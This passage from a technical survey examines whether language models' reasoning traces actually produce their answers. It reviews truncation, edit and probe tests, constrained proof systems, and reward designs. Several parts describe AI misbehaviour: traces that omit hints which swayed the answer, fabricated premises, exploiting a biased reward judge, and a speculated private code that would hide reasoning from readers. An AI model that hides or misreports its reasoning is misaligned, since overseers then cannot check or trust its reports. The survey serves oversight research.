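Later work found that truncation tests can overstate how much a model relies on its trace. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies a model that reasons about whether to intervene. Cutting the reasoning short changed many of its decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more. Disrupting the format alone pushed the model towards the decisions it makes without reasoning. The content still had some effect, because keeping the first half of the real reasoning brought the decisions closer to the original ones than filler did.

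The filler can also affect the result. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces the whole trace with a single "..." because earlier research found repeated filler less reliable. A well-formed trace from an unrelated problem might be a better control for a small forward-chaining model that was not trained on dots.

Another difficulty is that a truncated trace contains less information. According to *CRoS* (2026), training a model to score well on truncation tests can make its traces less informative, so its answers are closer to guesses and change more easily. Similarly, a model can score better on the mistake test by checking its work less. A higher score therefore does not always mean the answer follows from the steps.

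Some newer measures use probabilities instead of counting changed answers. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) takes a trace of T tokens and lets pₖ be the probability of the model's answer after the first k tokens. It defines the causal importance of the reasoning as

CIR = (1/T) Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The score is zero if no cut changes the probability of the answer.

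This measure can detect a change that is too small to switch the answer, but its value depends on the kind of question. If a model gives yes and no equal probability until the end of the trace and then becomes certain, the divergence is only about 31% of the maximum. On a question with thousands of possible answers, where pₖ could start near zero, a model that relied just as completely on the trace would score close to 100%.

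### Answers that stay the same for the wrong reason

A model that does not need its trace may still follow a misleading one, so the paper on CIR goes too far when it interprets a score of zero as showing that the answer depends only on the question. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested whether models need the trace and whether they follow a misleading one. They used five models and four kinds of yes/no question, with 50 correctly answered questions for each of the 20 combinations. Replacing the trace with dots changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations. But on questions about anachronisms, a trace with a mistake that implied the opposite answer changed more than half of every model's answers.

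On those questions, the internal computation and the text can each determine the answer. Removing the text makes little difference when the two agree, but when they conflict, the answer often follows the text. A forward-chaining model could behave the same way, answering F correctly from the question alone but switching to yes when its trace contains E. Detecting this would take both tests, because each shows only one of the two behaviors.

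Long traces often repeat information, which creates another kind of redundancy. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) describes four ways of altering single steps, including deletion, filler and paraphrase. All four had highly correlated effects on the outcome, even though paraphrase keeps a step's meaning and deletion removes it. The paper attributes this to the model's ability to recover the answer from other steps.

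Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, make the related point that a model may write a deleted step again. They also found that artificial edits had small and unstable effects on models' decisions. They recommend letting the model write many continuations from the same point and comparing those that have the property of interest with those that don't. In the running example, this would mean collecting cases in which the model itself wrote the wrong step, "New fact: E", but a well-trained model might make this mistake too rarely for the method to be practical.

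A model might also notice the edit and respond to the tampering. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, tested whether four large open models could detect such edits. Half of the traces had been changed, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Even when warned that their reasoning might have been altered, the models usually did only modestly better than chance, and without the warning they did no better. When told that one step had been changed, they located a paraphrased or missing step in only a few per cent of cases, but an inserted irrelevant step in 42.5% to 89.5%.

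These results make it less likely that models commonly recognize when they are being tested, but do not rule out silent repairs, in which a model writes the correct next step without reporting that the previous one was wrong.

### Problems that need written steps

The tests are easier to interpret on a problem that a model cannot solve without writing out steps. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) asks the model for the overall result of a sequence of rearrangements, each drawn from a set of 60. The order matters, and for long sequences no method with a fixed number of parallel stages is expected to do better than guessing. The trace gives the combined result after each rearrangement.

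Four-layer models trained with these traces were right every time on sequences of up to 128 items. When He and colleagues replaced the trace with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, close to the 1.7% expected from guessing. In this case, the drop clearly comes from losing the trace's content, because the model had no other way to get the answer.

Models without a trace could still handle short sequences. Two-layer models tracked about 8 items, four-layer models about 30, and eight-layer models about 110. A filler test on short sequences would therefore show less dependence on the trace in a deeper model, even if the deeper model had learned to write the same traces as a shallower one.

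He and colleagues prove more generally that if the replacement text does not use the content of the original trace, a transformer's accuracy cannot exceed the best that a fixed number of parallel stages can achieve on the task. Deep models can answer many randomly generated Horn problems directly, so this limit may be high for such problems, and filler might reduce the models' accuracy only slightly.

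The theorem also does not require a trace to be readable or accurate. A model could write its intermediate results in a private code, and its answer would then depend on a trace that readers could not understand.

### Where in the trace the answer settles

Cutting off the trace at every sentence can show when the answer appears. The researcher He and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model, on problems from the AIME mathematics competition. Given the first 25%, 50% and 75% of the trace, the model answered 13%, 33% and 60% of the problems correctly. The correct answer already appeared in that text in 16%, 38% and 68% of cases. So a model that keeps its answer after a cut may be copying it from the text that was kept.

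Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, use the same method to find the sentence that raises the model's confidence most. To test this boundary, they change some of the numbers before or after it by up to 5, in traces from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on AIME problems. The table gives the percentage of answers that stayed the same.

| Numbers changed | Before the boundary, later text removed | After the boundary, earlier text intact |
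|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61 | 95 |
| 50% | 27 | 72 |

Scalena and colleagues conclude that the text after the boundary has little or no effect on the answer. The 20% condition supports this, but changing half of the later numbers altered 28% of the answers, so that text still had an effect. Changing numbers after the boundary also leaves the model with a complete correct derivation to go back to, whereas changing them before it leaves only the damaged one.

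If a model relies on its forward-chaining steps, when it becomes confident should depend on whether the answer is yes or no. For D, it should become confident in a yes at "New fact: D". For F, no single derivation establishes the answer, so early confidence in a no would suggest that the model has worked out something it has not yet written.

### How a small model uses its trace

If a model is small enough, researchers can examine its internal computation as well as test how it responds to changes in the text. In *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, Davide Maltoni and Matteo Ferrara trained a model with only two layers, one attention head in each and no feed-forward blocks. Each problem gives five rules with one premise each, and the model has to decide whether one letter leads to another. For example, given the rules "C>D, A>B, B>C, E>F, D>E" and the query "A>F", the model writes the rules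 in order, from A>B to E>F, and then a 1 for yes.

The attention patterns suggest that it works as follows:

1. **Completing a rule.** In the question, the first layer copies the A of "A>B" to the position of B. When the model has written "A>", the second layer looks for the position that carries this copy and retrieves B.
2. **Finding the next rule.** After the model has written "A>B" and a comma, the first layer copies B to the comma. The second layer then finds the rule in the question that starts with B.
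3. **Deciding.** At the end, the second layer takes F from the query and checks whether it appears as a conclusion in the chain that the model has just written.

On 4,096 new problems, the second layer directed over 99% of its attention to the expected position when completing and finding rules. The decision step takes the answer from the written chain, and seems to check only whether F appears there, not whether a real rule led to it. Inserting an invented rule such as "B>F" into the chain should therefore change the answer from no to yes.

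Maltoni and Ferrara did not make such edits, and observing attention to the written steps does not prove that it causes the answer. But their model is less likely than a large one to reach the answer without using those steps. It has only two layers in which to trace five rules internally, and even a six-layer model failed to learn the task from answers alone.

In one training run, these mechanisms formed at different times. By epoch 50 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the model wrote every chain correctly but got the final decision right only 54.7% of the time. The decision mechanism developed about 15 epochs later, so for a while the model wrote correct traces that had almost no influence on its answers.

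### A path written in the opposite order

In their other task, a model can write a correct path that doesn't show how the model found it. The model receives the links of a branching tree with 16 numbered nodes and has to write the path from the root to a given end point. In one example, the path is 4, 8, 2, 5, 9. Node 4 has two branches, so the model cannot choose 8 without knowing which branch leads to 9.

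A six-layer model learned to solve this with 99.9% accuracy by working backwards. While processing the last token of the question, its layers find 5 as the parent of 9, then 2, 8 and 4. The model then writes the path forwards, so the written path is valid but runs in the opposite direction to the search. Earlier research on the same task suggests that when a path has more links than the model has layers, the model finds several parts at once and joins them.

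The two-layer model reached only 54% accuracy after 50 epochs when it had to give the path from the root to the end point. When Maltoni and Ferrara asked for the path from the end point to the root, it reached 99.7% after two epochs. Every node has only one parent, so each step toward the root follows from the one before. In whole forward-chaining runs, each step also follows from earlier ones, but trimmed proofs require the model to look ahead, as the path from the root does.

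### How traces and answers align during training

Pengmei and colleagues, in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, measured the relation between traces and answers throughout training. Their 12-layer models memorise facts about 1,000 made-up entities, then answer questions such as which of three people is tallest. The trace lists the heights before the answer. For every checkpoint, they calculated

gap = answer accuracy − accuracy of the whole output

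The whole output counts as correct only if both the trace and the answer are right, so the gap is the share of problems with a right answer and a wrong trace. It was close to zero early in training, when the model got almost everything wrong. It then grew to a peak and shrank as the traces became correct. On harder problems, the peak was higher and the gap closed later.

Pengmei and colleagues conclude that models find shortcuts to the answer before they learn to follow the trace. The gap between the scores for the answer and for the whole output is not enough to show this. If the true heights are 65, 72 and 68 and the trace gives the second as 70, the trace is wrong but still leads to the right person. A guess among three people would also be right a third of the time. In the sorting task, Pengmei and colleagues gave partial credit for a partly correct answer but none for a partly correct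 whole output, which widens the gap even when the trace is perfect.

Similarly, the closing of the gap shows only that correct answers increasingly come with correct traces, which could also happen if the model computed the two separately. Applying the edit test at each checkpoint would show whether the answer comes to depend on the trace.

### Reading the answer before the trace begins

If a model has settled on an answer before writing, its internal state should contain that answer. Cox and colleagues looked for it at the last token before the trace. They averaged the internal states that preceded a yes and those that preceded a no, and took the difference:

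w = μ_yes − μ_no

They then scored new questions by how closely the model's state pointed in the direction of w. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen yes case scores higher than a randomly chosen no case, so 0.5 is chance. On questions about anachronisms, social behaviour and sport, AUC was above 0.9 in 14 of 15 cases. On logical deduction, where written steps generally helped more, it was between 0.69 and 0.88.

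A high probe score means that the model's state before the trace contains information that predicts its eventual answer, but the model may not have settled on that answer yet. In Zhang and colleagues' rule-priority data, for example, problems with many rules usually have the answer yes. If a model encodes the number of rules but solves the problem entirely through its written steps, without using that number, a probe could still predict many of its answers from it. A low score is also inconclusive, since the answer may be present in a form that a simple probe cannot detect.

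In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), probes predicted with over 90% accuracy whether a model would use an external tool, before the model had written any reasoning. The accuracy fell during the reasoning, so either the decision was not fixed or it became harder for the probes to detect.

Researchers can test whether a direction affects a model's output by adding it to the model's internal state, a method called steering. Cox and colleagues found that adding or subtracting w switched the model's answer more often than adding a random perpendicular vector of the same length. In some cases the model wrote a false premise to support the new answer, such as "Lionel Messi is a basketball player". In others it wrote true premises but drew a conclusion that did not follow from them.

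The cases with unsupported conclusions show that the answer can change without a matching change in the reasoning. But Cox and colleagues steered the model at every token, including those of the answer, and they acknowledge that part of the effect may come from pushing the model directly towards saying yes or no. Steering only the trace would help to separate this direct effect from any effect that comes through the reasoning.

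### Information that a model may not use

*The Kinetics of Reasoning* shows that a probe and a causal test can give very different results. In models trained on answers alone, the probe read the answer best near the last layer, but the internal states that most affected the answer were in layers 1 to 7. In models trained with traces, the probe could read the answer at every layer once the trace was in place. Yet on the comparison and sorting tasks, the causal test found no single state clearly responsible. Several states may have carried the same information, so none was essential.

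Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) made a more thorough attempt to connect the two in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*. They trained a three-million-parameter model on a puzzle that involves combining up to six numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The traces include dead ends and backtracking. Early in the trace, probes predicted better than chance whether the final answer would be correct, and by the end their AUC was about 0.94. By then, however, much of the evidence is in the text itself, which shows whether the search has reached the target.

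Steering the model towards correctness did not reliably help. In one set of 256 problems, steering along the difference between average states corrected 5 wrong answers but made 4 correct ones wrong. Using a vector optimised to raise the probability of correct answers corrected 5 and made 3 wrong, while steering all 22 attention heads with the probe's directions corrected 3 and made 7 wrong. Steering at other layers, strengths and positions gave no consistent benefit either.

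This is good evidence that a signal can be readable without being useful for controlling the model, but it does not show that the model doesn't use the signal. The model might use it to decide when to backtrack. Detecting that a line of search has failed does not identify which move would succeed, so strengthening an internal sign of success would not necessarily help the model find the solution.

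## Building and rewarding systems so that the steps produce the answer

Tests on a finished model can only show whether its answer depends on its steps. A designer can force the answer to come through the trace by building a system in which the part that gives the answer receives little besides the steps. A designer can also reward a model during training for writing correct steps, but this can only make the traces valid, not faithful to how the model reached its answer.

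### One model selects, another infers

Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins (2022) found in *Selection-Inference* that language models were fairly good at single inferences but poor at chaining them. They therefore prompted a model to alternate between selecting statements and drawing an inference from them. On ten logic tasks, this more than doubled the performance of a 7-billion-parameter model.

In their later system, Creswell and Shanahan replaced the prompts with fine-tuned models of the same size, each with its own job and its own restricted view of the problem:

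| Part | What it sees | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Selection model | The question, the facts and rules, and earlier inferences | Labels of the statements to use next |
| Inference model | Only the selected statements | One new statement |
| Halter | The latest inference and the question | An answer, or "unknown" to continue |
| Value function | The question, the facts and rules, and the trace so far | A score for the latest step |

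In the running example with the query D, the selection model picks the labels of A, B and "if A and B then C". A program looks up these statements and passes them to the inference model, which has no access to the query. The inference model writes C, which is added to the available statements. In the next round, the selection model picks C and "if C then D", and the inference model produces D. The halter compares D with the query and outputs yes.

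The value function guides a search. At each step, the system tries several of the selection model's possible choices, keeps the traces with the best scores and extends each of them. Creswell and Shanahan trained the value function on correct partial proofs and on copies in which they had replaced one statement with a random one.

The selection model can only write labels, so every statement it selects comes from the problem or from an earlier inference. The answer then follows from the trace if the inference model makes no mistakes and the halter reads the answer off the last inference correctly.

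Both conditions almost held on the ProofWriter dataset. The inference model was right at least 99.9% of the time when given correct selections, and the halter was almost perfect when given correct proofs. On science questions, the halter reached only 88.8% even with correct proofs.

The halter also needs the question as input. For the multiple-choice science questions, it uses the question to determine when to stop, then chooses an answer from only the last inference and the options. On ProofWriter, it receives the question and the inference together. Creswell and Shanahan argue that this is safe because the dataset pairs every statement with its negation, so the question alone gives only a 50% chance of being right.

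The table compares their system with simpler ones on ProofWriter, with accuracy in per cent.

| System | All depths | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One model writes the proof and the answer | 65.4 | 60.4 |
| One model writes the proof and a halter answers, with search | 85.4 | 56.8 |
| Selection and inference with a halter, no search | 78.3 | 38.4 |
| Selection and inference with a halter and search | 88.1 | 63.4 |

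The 38.4% figure looks worse than it is because the single model always answers true or false, and so can score about 50% by guessing, whereas the other systems can return "unknown". When the selection-inference system did answer, it was nearly always right.

Most of the improvement over the single model came from the halter and the search. Separating selection from inference added only 2.7 points, but it improved the traces more. On the harder science questions, the system that wrote whole proofs was slightly more accurate with search (76.2% against 72.9%), but it made up facts in 40% of problems, while the selection-inference system made up none.

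### How a guess can steer the selection

Creswell and Shanahan also tested their system on ProofWriter problems that kept the rules but not the facts, so no valid proof was possible. The single model still answered 61.2% correctly, almost as many as with the facts, so it was mostly using shortcuts. The selection-inference system returned "unknown" for 69.7% of the problems, and they conclude that only this system reliably uses its trace.

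The results on the remaining problems complicate this conclusion. The system answered 30.3% of them and was right on 29.5%, so about 97% of its answers were correct, whereas guessing would have been right about half the time. Information about the answer must therefore have reached the halter without a valid derivation.

A guess is likely to enter the trace through the selection model, because that model sees the question. If the facts were removed from the running example, it could select "if C then D" because that rule mentions D. The inference model might then write D without having been given C, and the halter would answer yes. The answer would still come from the trace, but a guess would have determined what the trace contained.

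An inference model that never made mistakes would block this route, because F does not follow from any choice of statements in the running example. Even then, a guess could influence which valid steps the system takes, and the trace would not record why it took them. The design also cannot justify answering "no" for F, because that requires a complete run. Creswell and Shanahan avoided this problem by using only queries that the rules prove true or false.

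Using labels prevents a cruder kind of steering, inventing premises, because the model can only point to existing statements. In *Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning* (2025), models that had to select premises for syllogisms sometimes fabricated one, apparently to make an inference valid.

The selection-inference system is therefore faithful in its structure, because an observer knows exactly which text each part received. But every part is a large neural network, and the trace does not record the computation inside it.

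### One step at a time, without the question

*ProofWriter*, which came out two years earlier, hides the question from the steps altogether. Its model sees only the facts and rules, and produces one new conclusion with a one-step proof. A program adds the conclusion to the facts and runs the model again, until the model writes "None". The program then looks for the query among the conclusions. The running example would supply three training examples:

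| Facts given with the rules | Target |
|---|---|
| A, B | C, from A, B and "if A and B then C" |
| A, B, C | D, from C and "if C then D" |
| A, B, C, D | None |

The model therefore cannot choose steps that lead to a guessed answer, but it continues after it has reached the answer. The growing list of facts may also exceed the model's input limit, which was 512 tokens by default.

*ProofWriter* compared this method with a model that writes the whole proof and the answer at once, training both on problems up to depth 3. The table gives the percentages of correct answers and correct proofs under the closed-world assumption.

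| Depth | Answers, whole proof | Answers, stepwise | Proofs, whole proof | Proofs, stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.2 | 99.7 | 93.4 | 90.4 |
| 4 | 95.4 | 99.7 | 69.9 | 88.9 |
| 5 | 72.9 | 98.9 | 27.4 | 87.8 |

The stepwise method did much better than the whole-proof model only on proofs deeper than those in training. After training on problems up to depth 5, the whole-proof model got 89.3% of depth-5 proofs right.

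The team also checked whether the whole-proof model's answers were consistent with its proofs, by asking it about each step as a separate question. When the model trained to depth 3 produced depth-5 proofs, 27.4% were correct, but only 13.8% were correct and had every step confirmed by the model's separate answers. About half of its correct proofs therefore contained at least one step that those answers did not confirm.

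*ProofWriter* describes the stepwise proofs as faithful by definition, because they consist of steps that the model took. This is true of the order of the steps, since each earlier conclusion was in the input when the model derived the next one. The claim is weaker within a single step, because the model receives all the facts and rules and could reach a conclusion in some other way than from the statements it cites. Creswell and Shanahan's inference model receives only the statements that the trace cites, so it could not do this.

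### Allowing only valid steps

A third way to control the steps is to prevent the model from writing an invalid one. *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (Poesia, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) introduces LogicGuide, a tool that does this with a theorem prover. When the model starts a formal inference, the prover lists everything that follows in one step, and the model can only write an item from that list. At the start of the running example, the list would contain only C. When the list has several items, the model's probabilities determine which one it writes.

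The guarantee depends on the model's own translation of the problem into formal notation, which LogicGuide checks only for grammar. Mistranslation led to a formal proof of a wrong answer in only 1.6% of solutions, mostly because the model had missed a negation. More often, the model used inconsistent names and could not combine the rules to finish the proof. Models also sometimes took a series of valid steps that did not lead to a proof.

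With LogicGuide, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo were almost perfect on PrOntoQA, and their accuracy on ProofWriter rose from chance to about 80%. When no more inferences were possible, unguided models mostly guessed, while guided models declined to answer 78% of the time, although their prompts contained no example of declining.

Even when its steps are certified, a model may not use the conclusion they lead to. In one problem, GPT-3.5 Turbo correctly derived that Sam is a sheep, then wrote that this contradicted the fact that Sam is a snake. The problem did not rule out Sam being both, but the model stopped there without answering the question.

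### Later ways to separate the answer from the question

These systems used models that are now far out of date, but researchers have kept developing the idea of limiting what the answering part sees. *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (2024) trains a model to answer from its trace alone, without the question. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 19.6% to 57.1%. Across several tasks, the method came within three or four percentage points of a version that could also see the question. Corrupting the trace lowered the probability of the answer more than in comparable models that could see the question, which indicates that the answer depended more on the trace.

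Yet the model has seen the question when it writes the trace. For a yes/no problem, it could work out the answer internally and put it in a single word of the trace. The final answer would then depend entirely on the trace, even if the rest of the trace played no part in producing it.

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) includes a looser version for ordinary prompting. The model receives a question, the answers to several subquestions, and an instruction to rely entirely on those answers. This is easy to apply to an existing model, but the model can still read the original question and may not follow the instruction.

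### Rewarding answers and rewarding steps

Reinforcement learning can reward a model for its answer, its steps or both. An answer reward gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A step reward adds up scores for the individual steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes it as

R = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

where rₜ is the score for step t. Answer rewards are cheap, but they do not identify the step that caused a failure. Step rewards give more detailed feedback, but a badly designed one is easier to exploit.

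Step rewards often come from a second model trained to judge reasoning. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that such a judge can be biased and that the model being trained can learn to exploit it. A forward-chaining checker avoids this problem because it applies the rules exactly.

GRPO, the method used in the maze experiments, scores a group of attempts at the same problem and compares each with the others:

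advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model makes four attempts at the query D. The table gives three possible rewards for each attempt, with the advantage in brackets.

| Attempt | Answer reward | Share of valid steps | Passes every check |
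|---|---|---|---|
| A and B give C; C gives D; yes | 1 (+0.58) | 1 (+0.58) | 1 (+1.73) |
| A gives E; E gives D; yes | 1 (+0.58) | 0 (−1.73) | 0 (−0.58) |
| A and B give C; no | 0 (−1.73) | 1 (+0.58) | 0 (−0.58) |
| A and B give C; A and B give C; yes | 1 (+0.58) | 1 (+0.58) | 0 (−0.58) |

The answer reward gives the attempt with two invented rules the same score as the correct proof. Rewarding the share of valid steps fixes this but encourages the attempt that stops too early. Both rewards give full marks to the attempt that derives C twice and then answers yes without deriving D. Mixing them, as *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) does for school maths, would therefore not lower that attempt's score.

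Only the reward for passing every check, including those on stopping and on the answer, singles out the correct proof. But one fault in a long trace reduces this reward to zero. If every attempt in a group fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

Poesia and colleagues showed that checking steps helps when they used a simpler method, fine-tuning a model on its own successful solutions. PrOntoQA questions have only two possible answers, so many solutions reach the right one by luck. Training the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on all its unguided solutions with right answers did not meaningfully improve its accuracy. When the model used LogicGuide to write its solutions, training on all those with right answers raised accuracy from 72% to 80%. Training only on solutions in which the certified steps proved the answer raised it to 86%.

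### When answer rewards are enough

Answer rewards can nevertheless teach a model to write correct steps under certain conditions. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a task that amounts to forward chaining with one-premise rules. Each problem contains the links of two separate chains, in any order, and a starting point on one of them. For example, the chains might be A → B → C → D and W → X → Y → Z, with B as the starting point. The model writes one letter at a time until it writes D or Z, and gets a reward of 1 if that letter is D, the end of B's chain.

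As with Horn problems in general, a fixed number of layers cannot solve every such problem directly (under a standard assumption), but one layer is enough if the model writes out steps. The reward does not determine which steps the model should write, however. It could go straight from B to C to D, or move back and forth along the chain for a long time before reaching D, and still earn almost the full reward.

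Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that training leads to the direct route if a fixed share of the training problems start close to the end of a chain. The training time grows with the square of the chain's length, and the trained model also solves problems that start further away. If every problem starts far from the end, the model's behaviour hardly changes, even after a training time that grows exponentially with the chain's length.

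This is because an untrained model often jumps to an unrelated place, after which it is equally likely to end up on either chain. If it has a 10% chance of jumping at each step, it has a 59% chance of completing five steps without a jump, but only a 0.5% chance of completing 50. Forward steps therefore lead to the reward noticeably more often than other steps do on short problems, but on long ones the reward is almost independent of what the model did at the start.

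The proof covers an idealised one-layer model that already has a slight preference for forward steps. Ran-Milo and colleagues also tested the role of easy examples by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on systems of equations, with rewards for the answer and its format. They then measured accuracy on problems of difficulty 15:

| Difficulty of training problems | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9 |
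| 1 to 15 | 96.2 |
| 1 to 10 | 91.6 |

The model trained on difficulties 1 to 10 did far better on the hardest problems than the model trained only on those problems. Training only on very easy problems did not work either. On a version with a single chain of equations, a language model classified 98 of 100 correct solutions as following the natural method of tracing the chain back and then computing forward.

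The theorem describes conditions that favour answer rewards, in which the model cannot solve the task without steps and the two chains are interchangeable, so no shortcut reveals the right one. Neither condition is certain to hold for Horn problems, because Vompa and Tammet's deep models could answer many of them without steps and randomly generated problems contain shortcuts.

When these conditions don't hold, rewarding correct answers often improves only the answers. In the maze experiments, it raised accuracy without making the traces more valid. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* reports that accuracy can rise without the answer depending more on the trace or the trace becoming sufficient to establish the answer. For models that answer questions about images, *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found that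 training often reduced the share of responses whose trace was correct and agreed with the answer.

### When every attempt fails

Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, studied what happens when a model almost never succeeds at first. They call a model honest if it gives a conclusion only when the premises support it. They used two datasets. In GraphLA, the model must work out the price of a dish from a series of price comparisons. In GraphLI, it must decide whether a statement follows from a set of logical rules that aren't limited to Horn rules. In about half the problems, they broke the chain of reasoning, so the right answer was "Unknown" or "No".

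With GRPO alone, all three models trained on GraphLA learned to answer "Unknown" every time, which was correct for exactly half the problems. This was probably because all five attempts at an answerable problem usually failed, so their advantages were zero, while "Unknown" earned a reward on the unanswerable problems.

One remedy, Anchor, adds a correct written solution to each group. If all five attempts earn 0 and the added solution earns 1, the solution's advantage is about +2.24 and each attempt's is −0.45, so the model always has something to learn from. Another remedy is to train on easier problems first. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

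| Dataset | Model | GRPO | Anchor | Easy problems first | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphLA | Qwen-2.5-3B | 50.0 | 65.7 | 94.1 | 98.7 |
| GraphLA | Qwen-3-0.6B | 50.0 | 60.6 | 50.0 | 63.0 |
| GraphLA | Qwen-3-1.7B | 50.0 | 99.3 | 97.1 | 99.2 |
| GraphLI | Qwen-2.5-3B | 50.3 | 78.3 | 89.0 | 81.7 |
| GraphLI | Qwen-3-0.6B | 61.0 | 83.0 | 87.0 | 94.0 |
| GraphLI | Qwen-3-1.7B | 78.3 | 86.0 | 90.7 | 92.3 |

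Liu and colleagues say that Anchor consistently outperformed the alternatives, but starting with easy problems gave better results than Anchor in four of the table's six rows. That result fits the theorem about easy examples. Anchor's advantage is that it does not require a suitable set of easy problems. When Qwen-2.5-3B started with "easy" GraphLA problems that had eight variables instead of five, it failed completely.

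These scores measure honesty only through the final answer. A model that answers "Unknown" correctly may have explored every possible derivation or recognised some sign of a broken chain. Liu and colleagues also tried many kinds of step reward, including a language model as judge and automatic matching of intermediate values, and report that none helped.

### Making step rewards work

Ali, Wang and colleagues (2026) had more success using a logic solver as the checker in *Rewarding Novel Deductions*. Their model translates a puzzle's clues into formal notation, then alternates between explanations in English and formal statements that the solver can check. The reward depends on the answer, on whether the steps contradict the clues or the final solution, and on novelty. A step is novel if it follows from the clues but not from the earlier steps alone, and does not just repeat a clue. The second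 derivation of C in the earlier table would get no reward for novelty.

On ZebraLogic, a set of puzzles about matching people with their attributes, the percentages of fully solved puzzles were as follows:

| Model | Best answer-only reward | Step rewards without novelty | Step rewards with novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.6 | 19.3 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 67.3 | 61.4 | 73.7 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 49.0 | 53.7 | 55.7 |
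| Qwen3-8B | 70.9 | 69.4 | 77.9 |

Without the novelty reward, step rewards did worse than answer rewards for three of the four models. The details of a step reward therefore matter a lot, which may be why Liu and colleagues' attempts failed. The novelty reward also made the traces shorter. Qwen3-4B-Thinking averaged 22 steps to solve a puzzle with the novelty reward and 35 without it.

Valid steps do not guarantee a correct answer. After training with the full reward, 99% of the readable steps in Qwen3-4B-Thinking's failed attempts were valid. The model may have mistranslated a clue. The solver checks each step against the model's own translation, so every step can pass and still lead to the wrong solution. The model may also have stopped before it had derived enough. In SimpleLogic, the checker can avoid the translation problem by using the original rules, and its stopping check detects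 unfinished traces.

### What a step reward cannot detect

Even a perfect checker has only the question, the trace and the answer as input. Two models that produce the same text with the same probabilities therefore get the same reward on average, even if they compute that text differently. A model that finds the answer by a shortcut but also writes a correct derivation will pass every check unless the shortcut gives a wrong answer.

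A reward can target causal dependence if it also measures how the answer changes when the trace is altered. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* adds one reward for CIR, its measure of causal importance, and another for whether the trace is sufficient to establish the answer. Both properties improved with these rewards, and fine-tuning on a small set of expert solutions also improved them. But a higher score does not guarantee faithfulness, because less informative traces can also raise it.

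For forward chaining, a designer could ensure that the steps are valid and that the answer depends on them without such a reward. The model would write its derivation before seeing the query, a checker would reject invalid or unfinished runs, and a program would read the answer from the last list of facts. The trace still would not show how the model's layers produced each line.

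## What the evidence says about large reasoning models

Large reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1, also write a trace before they answer, but their training mostly rewards right answers and usually doesn't include steps supplied by a solver. The traces can run to many pages of ordinary prose, which no program can replay line by line. Researchers often use a cruder test instead. They add information to the question that sways the answer, then check whether the trace mentions it. Models often leave it out, though they usually write out their reasoning when they have to work out the added information.

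### Traces without an exact checker

A forward-chaining checker works because the question lists every permitted rule, but a chemistry question has no such list. A solver may use any true fact, skip steps, or try an approach and drop it, so many derivations are acceptable. A line such as "maybe energy conservation helps here" is neither valid nor invalid. Outsiders also rarely know the training data, so they can't tell whether a model derived a solution or remembered a similar one. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues add in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2026) that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not show users the original traces of their main models.

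Language models can judge such traces, but not reliably. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, had three OpenAI models judge analyses of possible security flaws in computer code. The judges saw the code, the trace, the answer and a reference answer. On 59 analyses by a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the judges' majority verdict ("correct", "partially correct" or "incorrect") matched the human label 42% of the time. Always answering "correct" would have matched it 53% of the time.

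In one case, the DeepSeek model wrongly claimed that stray null characters would make a program reserve too little memory for two copies of a string. The functions that measure and copy the string stop at the same null character, so the copies fit. All the judges accepted the claim. Stronger judges might have noticed the error, but a forward-chaining checker would not depend on the judge's skill.

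### The hint experiment

The test with planted information avoids judging the steps. It usually works as follows:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different, wrong answer.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

The "faithfulness rate" is the share of cases kept in step 3 that pass step 4. Suppose a model answers B, but switches to C when the question includes a Stanford professor's opinion that the answer is C. If the trace gives only scientific reasons for C, it omits the professor's opinion, which affected the answer.

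The design goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They planted biases in prompts, for instance by arranging the worked examples so that the positions of the right answers formed a pattern. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that these biases swayed the models' answers without appearing in their traces. The blog post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* treats this as evidence against a simple picture in which the question shapes the trace and the trace alone determines the answer.

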